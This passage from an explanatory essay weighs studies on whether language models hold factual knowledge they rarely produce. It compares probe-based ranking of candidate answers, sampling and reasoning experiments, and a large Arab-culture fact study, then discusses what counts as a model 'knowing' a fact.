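
This definition does not account for partial detail. It compares answers of the same type, such as one person with another, and the experiment excluded questions, such as those about birthplaces, that a city, a region or a country could all answer correctly.

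### The experiment

The roughly 1,700 test questions came from EntityQuestions, the dataset behind GRANOLA-EQ, and were about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples per question at temperature 1, and another language model judged which were correct. If the reference answer was not among the answers generated, the researchers added it to the list of candidates.

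They scored the candidates in three ways that use only output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier on the numbers a model computes while it processes a question and a candidate answer. They trained it on a separate set of questions that the models had answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, so that the classifier would learn to distinguish between answers to the same question rather than between easy and hard questions.

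The internal score gave a higher average $K$ than the output-based scores for all three models on all four kinds of question. It exceeded the best output-based score by an average of 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Of the scores based on a model's outputs, the best was always the one obtained by showing the model an answer and asking whether it was correct. This question alone therefore reveals some of the knowledge that sampling misses.

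### Answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from that many samples only about 5% of the time, so the correct answers to most of these questions must have been very improbable. Yet for 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it.

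Gekhman and colleagues also report how often each way of choosing an answer would succeed. These are averages over the three models:

| Test | Questions passed |
|---|---|
| The most frequent sample is correct | 22.0% |
| At least one sample is correct | 44.3% |
| The classifier's top choice among the samples is correct | 23.7% |
| The same, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |

Majority voting over 1,000 samples scored barely higher than greedy decoding, which got 21.2%. The classifier's success rate rose by about 8 points when the list always included the right answer. But of the 44.3% of questions with at least one correct sample, it chose a correct one for only about half. Some of those correct samples were probably lucky guesses.

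Voting can't return an answer that no sample contains. Merging can't return a new answer at the same level of detail as the samples either, because a merged answer has to follow from every sample.

A merged answer may be true even when every sample is wrong, because it is less specific. If the samples name several Scottish novelists but the real author is a different one, the samples merge into "a Scottish novelist". *Inside-Out* doesn't show how often a less specific answer would be right, because the judge accepted only the exact person or company.

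One of its examples shows what can happen. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma answered "BMW" with a probability of 76% and "Volvo" with about 1%. It never wrote "Volvo Buses", which the classifier ranked first. A vote would return "BMW". Almost four in five sets of 20 samples would contain no "Volvo" at all, so aggregation would usually return "BMW" as well. A set that included both could merge into "a European vehicle manufacturer", which is true. (The judge accepted "Volvo" as correct, so this question isn't among the 9%.)

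### Whether the classifier detects knowledge

Luck can't explain the 9%, because the questions about spouses had over 200 different candidate answers on average, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. But the classifier could have used something other than the model's knowledge of the fact.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much apparently hidden knowledge is present in a model's output probabilities. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A classifier reading the model's internal states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Ranking them by the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" was right 89% of the time. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but the gap tended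 to be smaller for invalid conclusions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's advantage shrank to less than one percentage point.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to *Inside-Out*, which used the probabilities behind the model's verdict, not just the verdict. A general bias towards calling answers correct doesn't affect how those probabilities rank answers to the same question, and the classifier still did better than they did. Villuri and colleagues also tested logic and maze tasks, where a model has to work out the answer instead of recalling it.

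Their other finding is harder to dismiss. When models had to write conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as or better than internal states did. The classifier in *Inside-Out* may also have relied on visible features, because the added reference answer was a tidy name from a database, while some of the competing answers were rare samples that may have been oddly worded. A good control would be to add a wrong name from the same database and count how often the classifier ranked it first.

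There is also evidence for hidden knowledge that doesn't depend on a classifier. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models, with reasoning turned on and off, on two sets of questions, most of which didn't require multiple steps to answer. They measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified.

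The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single sample still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The repeated sentence contains no facts, so the additional correct answers must have come from knowledge the model already had. Full reasoning helped more, partly because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer.

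### A larger study that found little hidden knowledge

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They tested models on each of 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of a model's eight samples were correct, weakly known if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and unknown otherwise.

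Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. For 91–98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight samples was correct. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the models have no sizable store of facts that they know but don't state. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | *Inside-Out* | Aijaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 1,700, on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels | 791,060 facts about Arab culture, in two languages |
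| Models | Three, with 7–9 billion parameters | Five, with 8–120 billion parameters |
| Samples per question | 1,000 at temperature 1 | 8 at temperature 0.7 |
| What counts as knowing | Ranking correct answers above wrong ones | Giving the correct answer in at least 75% of samples |
| What the classifier reads | The question and a candidate answer | The question only |

The missing answers in the second study can't rule out hidden knowledge, because hidden knowledge is by definition knowledge that samples don't show. Also, with only eight samples, an answer that has a 5% chance of appearing in each one would be missing from all eight about two thirds of the time.

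Aijaz and colleagues offer their classifier as further evidence. It did well at separating known from unknown facts before the model had written anything. But it wasn't given a candidate answer, so it couldn't show whether the model would have recognised the right one. It also may not reveal much about the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that one model's internal states usually predict another model's success on a question about as well as that model's own states do, because models tend to fail on the same questions. On factual questions where two models' results differed, a model's own states were slightly but consistently better predictors.

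#### The better arguments for missing knowledge

The effect of reasoning is stronger evidence. If the models had stored these facts but couldn't retrieve them, longer reasoning should have recovered many of them. For Gemma-4-12B, turning reasoning on raised the share of known facts only from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. For gpt-oss-120B, about 20 times as much reasoning added less than 5 percentage points in Arabic and about 2 in English.

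Different models also failed on much the same facts. For pairs of models from different families, the facts that both failed on made up 75–91% of those that at least one failed on. Most of this overlap arises because the models failed on so many facts. Two models that each missed 90% of the facts, independently and at random, would have an overlap of 82%. But the overlap was above chance for every pair, as we'd expect if the missed facts were rare in or absent from the text that all the models learned from.

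Shared failures could also mean that rare facts are hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least popular Wikipedia pages in their test, but could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts without reasoning. For the most popular pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. In models optimised for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had otherwise failed to recall, far more than it recovered for Arab culture. Perhaps the facts about Arab culture are missing from the models, while many of the facts in Calderon's test are stored but hard to recall.

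The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In *Inside-Out*, the 9% were about one in six of the questions with no correct sample. For the rest, the classifier didn't rank the right answer first either. Both studies are therefore consistent with models not knowing most of the answers they never give. Models could still have hidden knowledge of some of the Arabic facts, and ranking candidate answers for a few thousand of them would show how many.

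Yona and colleagues are also sceptical in their 2026 paper on metacognition. They doubt that models contain a usable signal of truth for every rare fact, partly because classifiers trained to detect truth often work poorly on new kinds of data. This is a good reason not to expect a classifier to uncover everything a model knows, but it doesn't account for the cases in which a classifier ranked the right answer first among hundreds.

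### Recognising, producing once and producing reliably

These studies use "know" for three different abilities, and it matters which one a tester measures.

A model that picks out the right spouse from 200 names must have some information about the marriage. Calling it ignorant would treat it like a model that ranks the names at random. This is the best case for counting recognition as knowledge. Calderon and colleagues add to it with reversed questions, such as asking which band played its first show at a certain club instead of where that band played its first show. Models answered the reversed questions correctly less often than the direct ones, but did just as well on both when they could choose from a list.

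The objection to counting a correct choice from a list as knowledge is that a model can sometimes find the right answer by ruling out the others, even if it can't say anything about the fact unprompted. A further problem with using a trained classifier is that the model itself may never use the information the researcher finds.

Checking whether a model gives the right answer at least once requires no list of candidate answers. There are so many possible authors that a model that names the right one in 100 samples has probably learned something about the book. Even a rare right answer is useful, since a search engine could check the candidates and further training could make the right one more frequent. *Thinking to Recall* uses this standard to find the limits of what a model can recall.

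But this standard is too easy to meet when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model knows only that Bils was born in 1958 and picks a day of that year at random for each sample. It would give the correct day, December 1, at least once in 1,000 samples about 94% of the time, compared with 2% for eight samples. The model would then count as knowing the birthday, although it is no more likely to give the right day than any other.

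Reliable production excludes most lucky guesses, and someone asking a single question needs it. It also has the most support from philosophy. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) review five philosophical definitions of knowledge and apply them to language models. Under one definition, a guess isn't knowledge because it isn't a belief, and a belief has to be consistent with everything that follows from it. A model that reliably gave Bils's birthday as December 1, 1958 but his year of birth as 1961 would fail this test. Calderon and colleagues are similarly strict. They say a model knows a fact only if most of its gradable answers are correct for each of four questions, which ask about the fact in two wordings and in both directions.

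The weakness of this standard is that the result depends on how the tester asks. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall. If telling a model to think step by step makes it answer correctly, it is odd to say that the model learned the fact from that instruction.

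"Knows" seems best defined as reliably producing the answer when the question is what a model will tell its users. But failing to produce an answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, so a tester should check whether the model can recognize the answer before concluding that it doesn't know it. For Bils's birthday, the tester could merge the samples into "1958", then show the model every date in that year and compare how likely it is to call each one correct. A model that knew only the year would rank the correct date, December 1, first about once in 365 tries. If models ranked the right day first much more often than that across many people, they would know more about those birthdays than the merged answers show.
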